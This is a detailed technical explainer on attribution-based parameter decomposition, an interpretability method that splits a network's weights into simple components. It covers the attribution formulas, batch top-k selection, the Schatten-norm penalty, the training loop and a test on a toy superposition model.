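Minimum description length is appealing partly because it can replace arbitrary choices, such as the degree of a polynomial. Filan expected it to determine how many components a network should have. Sharkey said that this only works once some other quantities are fixed, including the acceptable error and the level of simplicity. A researcher who insists on an almost perfect match to the network's output can ablate fewer components, so more of them count as active. The level of simplicity has to be set because APD trains on a continuous measure instead of rank itself.

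Filan suggested converting everything into bits. Researchers could treat output errors as probabilities, which have a natural length in bits, and round the weights to see how much precision the network needs. But he noted that the level of rounding might then become another setting to choose. Sharkey thought researchers could do better than APD did, but doubted they would get beyond a Pareto frontier, a range of decompositions in which any gain in one respect means a loss in another.

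In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues say that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity can conflict, so researchers still have to decide how much each one matters. Their method trains only rank-1 pieces and leaves grouping them for later. The 2026 paper groups them using α, but its authors tried few values of α and rarely used the groups, because they found most of the single pieces interpretable already.

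Researchers want a short description of the computation, including what happens at the nonlinear functions, but APD and its successors shorten only the description of the weights that the computation uses. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy and say that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Even a perfect way of choosing α would therefore optimise only the proxy.

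### Discovered or constructed?

Braun and colleagues think it reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description. Any components that meet this criterion would then be mechanisms. But elsewhere they write about recovering a network's unique set of mechanisms, if it has one, which suggests that mechanisms exist independently of the criterion.

Filan noted that the explanation of why components get shared assumes a true decomposition for training to approach, and he asked whether Sharkey believed in one. Sharkey was undecided. The designer of a toy network knows which parts they intended, but if someone else described the same network using more parts, or more complicated ones, the designer could only reply that their own explanation was better. Sharkey thought there might be no ground truth even in that case, just a preference for the shortest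 and simplest explanation. Later in the interview, he said that researchers have to be "opinionated" about what makes an explanation good.

Separate runs should agree if there is one right decomposition and the method can find it. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same language model from several random starting points and matched each rank-1 piece with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces and 1 for perfect agreement. The directions that the pieces read from and write to, compared separately, had a similarity of about 0.5. Transcoders trained on the model's final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained in the usual way, to match each layer's activations, scored 0.61 to 0.81.

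Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give these figures. They think a network may have many equally good decompositions, because training can succeed in many different ways. Alternatively, a best decomposition may exist that their training didn't find. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but not enough to treat the pieces from any one run as the network's only true parts.

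## Attribution and top-k selection: finding the components an input uses

To shorten the description of an input, APD has to work out which components that input uses. The strict ablation condition would identify them, but checking it would mean running the network once for every combination of ablations. Removing components one at a time would also be slow. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues trained 130 components on batches of 2,048 inputs, so a single training step would have taken 266,240 runs of the network. This method can also give the wrong answer. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, removing just one has no effect, so both seem unnecessary even though removing both would ruin the output.

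APD therefore uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each component. It uses the same gradients for every component, so each extra component only requires some multiplication and addition.

### From gradients to attributions

Ablating a component completely means subtracting its entry for each weight from that weight. The inner product of the gradients and the component, already used above to test the made-up experts, therefore estimates how far the output will fall:

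$$f_o(x \mid \theta^*) - f_o(x \mid \theta^* - P_c) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x \mid \theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i} P_{c,i}$$

Here *o* is one of the network's outputs and *i* indexes the individual weights. This is a first-order estimate. It uses the slope at the network's actual weights and assumes the slope stays constant all the way to full ablation.

Most networks have several outputs, so APD combines the estimates by taking their root mean square:

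$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \Big( \sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x \mid \theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i} P_{c,i} \Big)^2}$$

where *d* is the number of outputs. A_c(x) is the component's attribution on the input *x*. Squaring stops effects in opposite directions from cancelling, so a component that raises one output by 3 and lowers the other by 3 has an attribution of 3 instead of 0. With a single output, the attribution is just the size of the inner product without its sign.

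The formula also agrees with the strict ablation condition when components cancel each other. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, each has an attribution of 5, so both can count as active.

The estimate is exact when the output is a linear function of the weights. Take a model that computes 3x₁ + 2x₂, with weights (3, 2) and components (3, 0) and (0, 2). On the input (1, 0) it outputs 3. Each weight's gradient is the input it multiplies, so the gradients are (1, 0) and the attributions are 3 and 0. These match the actual effects of removing each component, since removing (3, 0) lowers the output by 3 and removing (0, 2) leaves it unchanged.

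Filan worried that gradients would make too many components look active. A car whose driver isn't braking would still slow down if someone altered the brakes to be always slightly on, so the car is sensitive to its brakes even when the driver doesn't need them. Sharkey replied that the gradient is used to approximate the effect of one particular change, removing the component entirely. The inner product restricts the estimate to that change. If the linear model had a third input with a value of 1 and a weight of 0, that weight's gradient would be 1, because raising the weight would change the output. But a component with a zero in that position has nothing there to remove, so the weight adds nothing to its attribution.

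### Where the estimate fails

A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number *z* to a value between 0 and 1. If a model multiplies its input by a weight of 10 and applies a sigmoid, the input 1 gives an output of 0.99995. The gradient there is only about 0.000045, so a component containing the whole weight has an attribution of about 0.0005. But removing the weight lowers the output by about 0.5, roughly a thousand times the attribution's estimate.

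Attention heads can have the same problem. A head gives each position in the text a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With only two positions, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, the softmax is saturated, and small changes to the scores have almost no effect. The weights that produce the scores then have tiny gradients, although removing them could shift the head's attention to a different position. A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement thought it was backwards for an attribution method to ignore what a network has learned to do reliably, since this is presumably some of its most important structure.

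Researchers at Google DeepMind had already studied such errors in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing activations. In *AtP* (2024), they describe two classes of failure that lead to false negatives, meaning parts of a network that matter but get low scores. They propose using gradients to narrow down the candidates and then testing the remaining ones exactly, whereas APD selects its components from the gradient estimate alone.

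Attributions can also be too high. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 10 and a bias of −9. On an input of 1, it outputs ReLU(10 − 9) = 1. The weight's gradient is 1, so a component containing that weight gets an attribution of 10, but removing the component only lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0.

Attribution is also too high for a component that spans several layers, because the formula counts the component's effect once per layer. In the six-weight network, the component (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) contains all the weights of one neuron, and removing it on the input (1, 3) lowers the output from 5 to 0. Its attribution is 10, because the formula adds the effect of removing its input weights alone, which is 5, to the effect of removing its output weight alone, which is also 5. The overcounting does no harm if all the components span the same number of layers, because APD only uses attributions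 to rank them. Otherwise, a two-layer component with an effect of 5 could outrank a single-layer component with an effect of 8.

It is unclear how much these errors matter in practice. Apollo Research said that earlier versions of APD removed components one by one, and that this made little difference to the attributions. That comparison was mostly on a small network with hand-set weights and no attention heads, so it couldn't have revealed the softmax problem. Sharkey told Filan that gradients worked badly on this same network. If removing components one by one gave similar attributions, better estimates of individual effects might not have helped much. Another commenter found that gradient attributions almost matched ablation results in Mamba, a language-model architecture, and saw similar agreement in transformers.

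Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as one possible improvement. This technique averages the gradient along the path from the full component to none of it. In the sigmoid example, averaging ten gradients at evenly spaced points gives an estimate of 0.50, which is almost exactly right, but it takes ten gradient calculations instead of one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, replaces gradient attributions with small networks trained to predict which components an input needs.

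### Choosing components across a batch

Once APD has the attributions, it keeps the components with the largest ones and drops the rest. The simplest rule, top-k, keeps the same number of components, *k*, for every input. This is awkward because some inputs use more components than others. For example, the smallest toy model in the APD paper has five input features, each present 5% of the time, so about 77% of its inputs contain no features.

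APD uses batch top-k, a technique from sparse autoencoders. It pools the attributions from a batch of inputs and keeps the largest, so that *k* components are active per input on average. A single input can have several active components or none, and *k* doesn't have to be a whole number. For the five-feature model, Braun and colleagues set *k* to 0.211, which allows 432 component activations in a batch of 2,048 inputs.

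The six-weight network, split into one component per neuron, shows how this works. With four inputs and *k* = 1, batch top-k keeps the four largest of the eight attributions:

| Input | Target output | Attribution of (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | Attribution of (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 4) | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 5 | 10 | 0 | (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| (1, −3) | 16 | 0 | 32 | (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 4) |
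| (1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 8 | Both |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Each nonzero attribution is twice the real effect because both components span two layers, but the attributions are still in the right order. Ordinary top-k with *k* = 1 would keep only one component for (1, 0), giving an output of 4 instead of 6, and would keep an unnecessary component for (0, 0).

A drawback of pooling is that whether a component counts as active on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose (3, 0) replaces (0, 0). Its attributions are 12 and 24, so the four largest in the batch become 32, 24, 12 and 10. The input (1, 0) loses both of its components, and its output drops to 0, although the network processes it as before. Inputs that produce large outputs tend to have large attributions, so their components can be selected in place of ones the network uses on smaller inputs.

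The user also has to choose *k*. Sharkey told Filan that the researchers searched for values that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were in their toy models. This isn't possible for a network whose mechanisms are unknown, and a poor choice of *k* can split one mechanism across several components or combine two in one.

### The sparse forward pass

For each input, APD adds up the selected components and runs the network again with this sum as its weights. With s_c(x) equal to 1 for a selected component and 0 for any other, the weights for this sparse forward pass are

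$$\kappa(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x)\, P_c$$

The minimality loss compares the resulting output with the target network's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x) = D\big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big)$$

*D* measures distance, such as the squared error. For a language model, *D* could be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. All four inputs in the table have a loss of zero. Under ordinary top-k, the output of 4 instead of 6 would give a squared error of 4.

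Despite its name, the minimality loss measures error, not the number of active components. The description-length formula treats that number as a quantity to reduce, whereas APD fixes its average, *k*, in advance and reduces the resulting error. The two goals are approximately the same if *k* is small, but if *k* is larger than necessary, this loss does not penalize the extra components.

### How components specialise

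The components start out random, so at first several of them may contain part of the same mechanism. Sharkey explained to Filan that top-k selection separates these components because they are unlikely to be equally active. APD selects the one with the largest attribution, and training makes it better at reproducing the target network's output on that input. Its attribution grows, so APD is more likely to select it again for similar inputs.

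For example, suppose a linear network multiplies a feature by 3, and two components contribute 1.6 and 1.4 to that weight. When the feature has a value of 1, the attributions are 1.6 and 1.4. If APD can select only one component, it selects the larger, and the sparse forward pass outputs 1.6 instead of 3. The minimality loss is 1.4², or 1.96, and training reduces it by increasing the selected component. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step increases that component from 1.6 to 1.88.

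The two components now add up to 3.28, more than the target weight, so the faithfulness loss pushes both down. The minimality loss still pushes the selected component up, more strongly than the faithfulness loss pushes it down. After the next step, with both losses weighted equally, the components are at about 2.05 and 1.34. Both losses reach zero only when the selected component has the whole weight and the other has none. The other component can then specialise in a different feature, if it has the largest attribution there.

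The same feedback can reinforce a mistake. Selection is a yes-or-no decision, so the minimality loss can adjust the selected components but can't correct the selection itself. For example, if the sigmoid model had a small added term, one component could supply the weight of 10 and another could raise the output by 0.01. If APD can select only one, it selects the minor component, whose attribution is 0.01, over the component that supplies the weight, whose attribution is 0.0005. The sparse forward pass then outputs 0.51 instead of 1.01, and training pushes the minor component to make up the missing 0.5.

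### Matching hidden activations

A low minimality loss shows only that the selected components give the right output. They might compute it differently from the target network, and imperfect attributions make this more likely. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for differences between the hidden activations in the sparse forward pass and those in the target network. They also expected the penalty to make deeper networks easier to decompose, because APD can match the target layer by layer instead of relearning everything from the final output.

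This penalty would catch one of the made-up experts described earlier. On the input (1, 3), the expert (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 1) gives the right output, 5, but uses the wrong neuron. Its two neurons have activations (0, 5), while the target network's have (5, 0), so the squared difference is 50. The repaired expert, (5, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), reproduces (5, 0) exactly even though it ignores the second input. Matching hidden activations therefore excludes some false decompositions, but not all.

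Matching too many of the target network's activations causes a different problem. According to theories of computation in superposition, unused components add noise to the inputs of a nonlinear function, which then removes it. In the example of three features in two dimensions, when only the first feature is present, the target network's values before the ReLU are (1, −0.5, −0.5). A sparse forward pass with only the first feature's component gives (1, 0, 0). After the ReLU, both are (1, 0, 0). Penalizing the difference between the pre-ReLU values would train the component to reproduce interference that the ReLU removes.

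In the networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, Braun and colleagues matched the activations just after the nonlinear function, which filters out some of this noise. They don't think APD should match the target network's activations everywhere, and they describe finding a principled balance as an open problem.

### Training the dropped components

APD trains the selected components to reproduce the output. Filan suggested also training the dropped components to matter less on that input. Sharkey thought this might be useful and possible, perhaps with a third forward pass, but wondered whether it would be hard to separate the influence of different components. He didn't recall the team trying it.

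In the linear example, the dropped component shrank only because the faithfulness loss required the weights to add up to 3. If a third component had offset the excess, the dropped one could have stayed at 1.4. Filan's proposal would have put direct pressure on it to shrink. The random ablations in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* have a similar effect, because they leave some of each unneeded piece in the network, and any piece that still changes the output increases the loss.

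Sharkey mentioned an alternative version of APD that also does something like this. It penalises every component's attribution directly:

$$\text{penalty}(x) = A_1(x)^p + A_2(x)^p + \dots + A_C(x)^p, \qquad 0 < p \le 1$$

With *p* = 0.5, attributions of 4 and 0 have a penalty of 2, while attributions of 2 and 2 have a penalty of about 2.83, so training favours concentrating the same total in fewer components. Smaller attributions have a higher penalty per unit. An attribution of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.1, or 10 per unit, compared with 0.5 per unit for an attribution of 4. If the components add up to the target weights, their inner products with the gradients add up to a fixed total on each input, so the penalty can't shrink them all to zero.

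This was the original version of APD, and Sharkey later came up with the top-k version. The penalty doesn't require choosing *k*, but it does require choosing *p* and how heavily to weight the penalty. Braun and colleagues report that it worked less well in early trials, for reasons they didn't identify, and that they didn't explore it thoroughly. One weakness is that it replaces the sparse forward pass, so training never tests whether the network can do without the components that have low attributions. In the sigmoid example, the penalty would treat a component with a large effect as almost inactive, and no reconstruction error would reveal the mistake. It is unknown whether this weakness explains the poorer results.

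### Active components and active latents

Like APD components, a transcoder's latents are active on only some inputs, but the criterion is different. A latent is active if its value exceeds a threshold during the forward pass, which filters out interference from other features in superposition. APD instead uses attributions to filter, treating a component as active if it has enough causal influence on the output.

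Both methods can give the same answer. In the three-feature example, with only the first feature present, a transcoder latent for the second feature would have a value of −0.5, and a threshold at zero would make it inactive. The second feature's parameter component also contributes −0.5 before the ReLU, but the ReLU blocks that contribution and has zero gradient there, so the component's attribution is zero.

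A latent's activation and a component's attribution can disagree when a later layer determines whether a signal affects the output. A latent with a high value is active even if the rest of the network doesn't use it, whereas a component with the same strong local effect would have no attribution if the output didn't depend on it. In their 2026 language-model paper, Bushnaq and colleagues measured both how strongly a piece of a matrix responds to the activations arriving at its layer and whether the final output depends on that piece. They expect superposition to make many more pieces respond locally than are causally important.

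The causal definition fits APD's aim of finding the parts a computation depends on, but it means that APD can't tell which components are active until the network has finished running. In a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, a gate decides which of several separate subnetworks, called experts, to run on each input. In a comment on their announcement, the researchers at Apollo Research said that such a model would probably break if it ignored the gate and ran all its experts at once. An APD decomposition can run with all its components present, because the unused ones should barely affect the result.

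These differences make it hard to compare how sparse two decompositions are. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, they counted active units per matrix, by the number needed to reconstruct a layer's output, and by the number of parameters in those units. Under all three counts, their method gave more accurate predictions for the same number of active units. However, they trained it to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations, which they acknowledge is arguably unfair to the transcoders. When they trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, their method no longer did better in every case, though it still generalized better to objectives it hadn't been trained on.

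## Simplicity: penalising rank, and the complete training objective

The faithfulness and minimality losses are both zero when a single component contains the whole network, so APD needs a third loss, which is lower when each component is simpler.

### Why low rank counts as simple

Sharkey told Filan that a simple component should use as little computational machinery as possible, and that the researchers settled on rank to measure this. Each extra unit of rank lets a matrix act on another independent direction. For a component with several matrices, APD adds up their ranks, which gives the total-rank term in the description length. Sharkey said the researchers weren't fully happy with this definition but thought it reasonable.

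Rank ignores how a matrix's directions line up with the neurons. Filan pointed out that an identity matrix therefore counts as no simpler than an odd rotation and stretching of the same number of dimensions. He found this plausible, since the neurons in one layer needn't correspond to neurons in the next. He was less sure about measuring each component separately, as if two components in the same layer had nothing in common. Sharkey was willing to accept that, because APD is meant to find parts that have as little to do with each other as possible.

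If rank 1 is as simple as a matrix can get, APD could have required every component to have rank 1. The researchers didn't want this because some computations seem to be irreducibly multidimensional. Sharkey's example was again the circle of weekdays. Suppose a network has to find the following day. It can do so by rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & -0.78 \\ 0.78 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 \\ 0.78 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.78 \\ 0.62 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

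The left-hand piece alone maps Monday, at (1, 0), to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), but the other six days need both pieces. The split is also arbitrary, because any other pair of perpendicular reading directions would work as well. If the days are equally common, the merging rule from the description-length section favours one rank-2 component. A reader would probably also find "move on one day" easier to understand than either piece.

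The link between rank and description length is weaker than it looks. A commenter on Apollo Research's announcement noted that APD calculates one attribution per component, which takes the same number of bits to record whatever the component's rank. With 1,024 components and 8 bits of precision, a merged pair of rank-1 pieces would take 18 bits rather than 26, and description length would give no reason to penalise rank. One of the researchers replied that the formula counts a separate attribution for every rank-1 piece, but called this part of the maths "still kind of unsatisfying". Someone who only wants to know which components to run does not need the separate attributions. The commenter thought that researchers could still penalise rank as a natural measure of simplicity, but that this would be a separate assumption and would not follow from minimising description length.

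### Replacing rank with the Schatten norm

Rank changes only in jumps, so training by gradient descent requires a substitute for it. In the earlier matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01, shrinking the 0.01 to 0.001 leaves the rank at 2, so the gradient of the rank is zero and can't guide training.

APD instead penalises a sum of powers of the singular values:

$$\|M\|_p^p = \sum_m \sigma_m^p, \qquad 0 < p \le 1$$

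Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix *M*, and the sum is its Schatten norm raised to the power *p*. (Below *p* = 1 the Schatten norm is a quasi-norm, because it breaks the triangle inequality.) The table shows the sum for three pairs of singular values. The *p* = 2 column is only for comparison. It gives the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries, an ordinary measure of size.

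| Singular values | Rank | *p* = 2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 2 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1.67 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

The matrices with singular values (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) are almost the same size, but the rank-1 matrix has a lower penalty at *p* = 1 and a much lower one at *p* = 0.5. A matrix with singular values (0.5, 0.5) has a penalty no higher than the rank-1 matrix's at *p* = 1, but a higher one at *p* = 0.5, so a smaller *p* favours low rank more strongly.

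*A Perturbation Inequality for the Schatten-p Quasi-Norm* (2012) notes that the sum approaches the rank as *p* approaches zero, because every nonzero singular value then contributes nearly 1. For the singular values 3 and 0.01, the sum is 1.83 at *p* = 0.5 and 1.97 at *p* = 0.01. The paper is about recovering low-rank matrices from limited measurements. For that problem, methods with *p* below 1 generally do better in practice than those with *p* = 1, although their theory is less developed.

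However, a small *p* makes training harder. When *p* is below 1, the penalty is not convex, so it can rise between two good solutions. At *p* = 0.5, singular values of 1 and 0 have a penalty of 1 whichever direction has the 1, but moving gradually between the two arrangements passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the penalty is 1.41. Training can therefore get stuck with the direction it strengthened first. The slope also becomes very steep near zero. At *p* = 0.5, it is 0.5 for a singular value of 1 and 50 for a singular value of 0.0001. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, an online post that tested APD on an identity matrix, recommends adding a small constant to avoid the resulting numerical problems. Braun and colleagues set *p* to 0.9 or 1 in their experiments.

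### Avoiding singular value decompositions

Calculating singular values for every matrix of every component at every training step would be slow. APD avoids this by never storing a component's matrix directly. It stores pairs of vectors, *U* and *V*, whose outer products add up to the matrix, and trains those vectors:

$$P_{c,l} = \sum_m U_{c,l,m} V_{c,l,m}^\top$$

The penalty then uses the length of *U* times the length of *V* in place of each singular value:

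$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \; \sum_{l,m} \big(\|U_{c,l,m}\| \, \|V_{c,l,m}\|\big)^p$$

The product of lengths is the singular value of that one outer product, but the whole matrix can have different singular values. The rank-1 matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), has only one nonzero singular value, 7.07. Its penalty at *p* = 1 is also 7.07 when it is written as a single outer product, but 8.94 when it is written column by column, as a sum of two outer products with singular values 6.71 and 2.24. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving everything into one pair of vectors, without changing the matrix.

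This works in general because of a theorem in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm* (Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2020). The lowest value this sum can take, over all ways of writing a matrix as outer products, equals the sum of powers of its singular values, and the singular value decomposition reaches that minimum. The factorised penalty is therefore never too low, and it is exact when the vectors line up with the matrix's singular directions. Giampouras and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, factorising doesn't add bad solutions where training could get stuck. They showed this for fitting one matrix to data, but APD fits many at once and keeps changing which ones are active, so the guarantee doesn't carry over automatically.

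The number of pairs also limits a component's rank. Braun and colleagues often allowed enough pairs for full rank, although Apollo Research noticed that a tighter limit tended to make training more stable.

### Penalising only active components

The simplicity loss for an input counts only the components that batch top-k has selected for that input. A component active on 20 of the 2,048 inputs in a batch adds to the penalty on only those 20, so a complicated mechanism that the network rarely uses adds little to the average.

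A component that is never active can have any rank without adding to the loss. This allowed the earlier false split of the doubling layer, in which three specialised rank-1 components needed a rank-2 remainder to make the weights add up.

### Shrinking instead of simplifying

Halving every entry of a matrix leaves its rank unchanged but halves its penalty at *p* = 1. APD can therefore reduce the simplicity loss by shrinking the entries of active components rather than lowering their rank.

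The post on linear maps reports an extreme case of this. Its target was an identity matrix, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. When the minimality loss had little weight, APD made every component a scaled-down copy of the identity. Each copy had full rank and the few active ones reconstructed the target poorly, but their penalty was low. With more weight on minimality, training kept using the same few components and the reconstruction was good. The post counts this as a success, since components that are always active together can be merged.

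As a remedy, the post proposes measuring the Schatten norm relative to the matrix's overall size. For a matrix with singular values (0.7, 0.7), the ratio at *p* = 1 is 1.4/√0.98 ≈ 1.41, and it stays the same however much the matrix shrinks. For any rank-1 matrix, the ratio is 1. With this change, the active components were visibly low-rank even when minimality had little weight, though they still reconstructed the output poorly. The post does not recommend the new loss as a replacement.

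A milder version of the problem appears even when the reconstruction is good. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by 3, the input is 1, and the simplicity loss has a weight of 0.2 at *p* = 1. The active component's weight *w* then minimises the sum of the error (3 − *w*)² and the penalty 0.2*w*, which gives *w* = 2.9. An inactive component can supply the missing 0.1, so the faithfulness loss doesn't correct it. Braun and colleagues suspect that this trade-off caused some of the shrinkage in their experiments.

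### What rank leaves out

Rotations within a layer don't change the measure, but spreading a mechanism over more layers can increase it. For example, in a network where each layer adds its output to its input, one mechanism might process a single feature with ten neurons in the same layer. All ten respond to the same direction and contribute to the same output, so the mechanism's input and output matrices each have rank 1, for a total of 2. If five of the neurons move to the next layer, the network can still compute the same function, as long as the first group's output doesn't affect the second group. But the mechanism now has four rank-1 matrices, so its total rank is 4.

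The layout also affects how much a component's total rank falls when training leaves weights out of it. In the one-layer version, dropping five neurons from the component leaves its total rank at 2. In the two-layer version, dropping the five neurons in one layer halves the total rank, and another component can absorb the missing weights. This may be one reason why mechanisms that span several layers would be harder to recover, as Braun and colleagues expect.

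Unlike rank, the Schatten norm depends on how a component's weights are scaled across layers. In the six-weight network, doubling the first neuron's input weights and halving its output weight, as in the earlier example, leaves the total rank of its component at 2 but raises the penalty at *p* = 1 from 3.24 to 4.97.

Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that stays the same whenever the underlying algorithm does. They speculatively suggest a version of the local learning coefficient, which comes from a mathematical theory of how far a model's weights can change without affecting its performance. The coefficient describes how quickly the range of acceptable weights shrinks as the permitted error falls. Suppose a model has two weights and its error is the sum of their squared deviations from the ideal values. The acceptable weights form a disc, and reducing the permitted error by a factor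 of 100 reduces the disc's area by the same factor. If only one of the weights matters, they form a strip, and its area falls by a factor of 10. The coefficient is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, so a lower value means that the model depends less on its weights. Because the coefficient measures the effect of changing weights in any layer, it could in principle be the same for the one-layer and two-layer mechanisms. Braun and colleagues report no experiments with it.

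A low-rank component can also contain several mechanisms, as in the double-purpose pieces mentioned earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example, a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-1 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so the sum of each group still has rank 1. Measured by rank alone, a decomposition into eight components is therefore as simple as one into 64. The paper's dataset-wide penalty is meant to encourage splitting the groups into individual circuits, but Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that it is the best way to measure simplicity either.

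### The complete objective

APD adds the three losses together, with weights β and α:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{faithfulness loss} + \beta \times \text{minimality loss} + \alpha \times \text{simplicity loss}$$

In the description-length formula, α was the number of bits per unit of rank. It doesn't have that meaning here, because the simplicity loss no longer counts ranks and the minimality loss measures error rather than the number of active components. Braun and colleagues had to choose both weights by experiment for each network.

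The six-weight network shows how the losses work together. The table uses the four inputs from the previous section, with *k* = 1 and *p* = 1, and averages the minimality and simplicity losses over the inputs:

| Decomposition | Faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network as one component | 0 | 0 | 7.73 |
| Two identical half-strength copies | 0 | 6.25 | 3.86 |
| One component per neuron | 0 | 0 | 4.33 |

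The half-strength copies have the lowest simplicity loss. But batch top-k selects both copies for (1, −3) and (1, 0) and neither for (1, 3), so the output for (1, 3) is 0 instead of 5. With α = β = 1, the total loss is 7.73 for the whole network, 10.11 for the copies and 4.33 for the split by neuron.

### One training step

Sharkey described a training step to Filan as two forward passes and two backward passes. In full, it looks like this:

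```
Fixed:    target weights W, biases b
Trained:  vectors U and V for C components (random at the start)
Settings: k, p, alpha, beta

For each batch of B inputs:

  1. Build the components
     P[c, l] = sum over m of outer(U[c, l, m], V[c, l, m])

  2. Run the target network and calculate attributions
     y[x]    = f(x; W, b)
     g[x, o] = gradient of output o with respect to W
               (one backward pass per output)
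     A[x, c] = root mean square over o of (g[x, o] · P[c])

  3. Select components with batch top-k
     s[x, c] = 1 for the k × B largest values of A, otherwise 0

  4. Run the sparse forward pass
     K[x]     = sum over c of s[x, c] × P[c]
     y_hat[x] = f(x; K[x], b)

  5. Calculate the losses
     faithful = sum of squares of (W − sum over c of P[c])
     minimal  = mean over x of D(y[x], y_hat[x])
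     simple   = mean over x of: sum over c of s[x, c] ×
                sum over l, m of (|U[c, l, m]| × |V[c, l, m]|)^p
     loss     = faithful + beta × minimal + alpha × simple

  6. Run a backward pass on the loss and update U and V,
     treating s as constant
```

Some experiments add a term to step 5 for matching hidden activations. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues also rescaled every *U* to length 1 at each training step. This removes a redundancy, since doubling *U* and halving *V* gives the same matrix, but they expect the rescaling would have been unnecessary with other settings.

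The biases *b* are the same in both forward passes, because APD doesn't decompose them. It could decompose them by treating each layer's biases as an extra column of its weight matrix, multiplied by a constant input of 1, but Braun and colleagues left this out for simplicity. As a result, a component never includes the biases that belong to its mechanism, and every sparse forward pass includes the biases of mechanisms the input doesn't use.

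The number of components, *C*, has to be larger than the number of mechanisms because some components "die" during training, meaning that no training input activates them any more. The minimality and simplicity losses change only selected components, so once a component's attributions are too small for it to be selected on any input, only the faithfulness loss affects it. Braun and colleagues therefore started with 130 components for a network that computes 100 functions, and 200 for a two-layer version.

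Dead components can still hold large weights, because the faithfulness loss constrains only the sum of all the components. The weights of two dead components can cancel each other out, or they can make up for weights that the active components have lost through shrinkage.

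## Test on a toy model of superposition

To find out whether training on these losses recovers real mechanisms, Braun and colleagues needed networks whose mechanisms they already knew. They took the simplest one from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who had built it to show that superposition occurs in trained networks. The network has to copy its input through a layer that is too narrow for it:

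$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The input *x* is a list of features, most of them zero and the rest random numbers between 0 and 1. The matrix *W* compresses this list into the narrow layer, its transpose expands it again, and *b* is a bias. In the smallest version, *W* maps five features to two dimensions, so it has two rows and five columns. *Wx* is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's value, so each column is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

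Superposition in this model requires both the ReLU and sparse inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the network stores only as many features as the layer has dimensions. With the ReLU but with features that are usually present, it stores only the two most important of five features. When five equally important features are each present only 5% of the time, it stores all five, and their columns form a regular pentagon.

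### Why the columns should be the mechanisms

Consider an idealised pentagon whose columns all have length 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

If feature 1 is 1 and the others are absent, the narrow layer holds (1, 0). Expanding this gives about (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), where every value after the first is interference. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 or lower removes the other two. With a bias of −0.31, the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The bias also lowers the first value, which should be 1, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate with longer columns.

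If we replace every column except the first with zeros, the values before the bias become (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the output is again (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Column 1 is therefore enough to produce the output for this input.

Braun and colleagues therefore propose five matrices as the mechanisms, each with one column of *W* and zeros elsewhere. They are faithful because they add up to *W*, simple because each has rank 1, and minimal because an input with one feature needs only one matrix. On such inputs they also pass the strict ablation condition in the idealised pentagon, because leaving in any fraction of another column adds at most 0.31 to that column's output, and the bias cancels it.

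The match is less exact when several features are present. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the full network makes a mistake, outputting about 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for everything else. Columns 1 and 3 alone give 0 everywhere, so reproducing the mistake requires column 2 as well. The mismatch has little effect on average, because only about 2% of inputs contain more than one feature.

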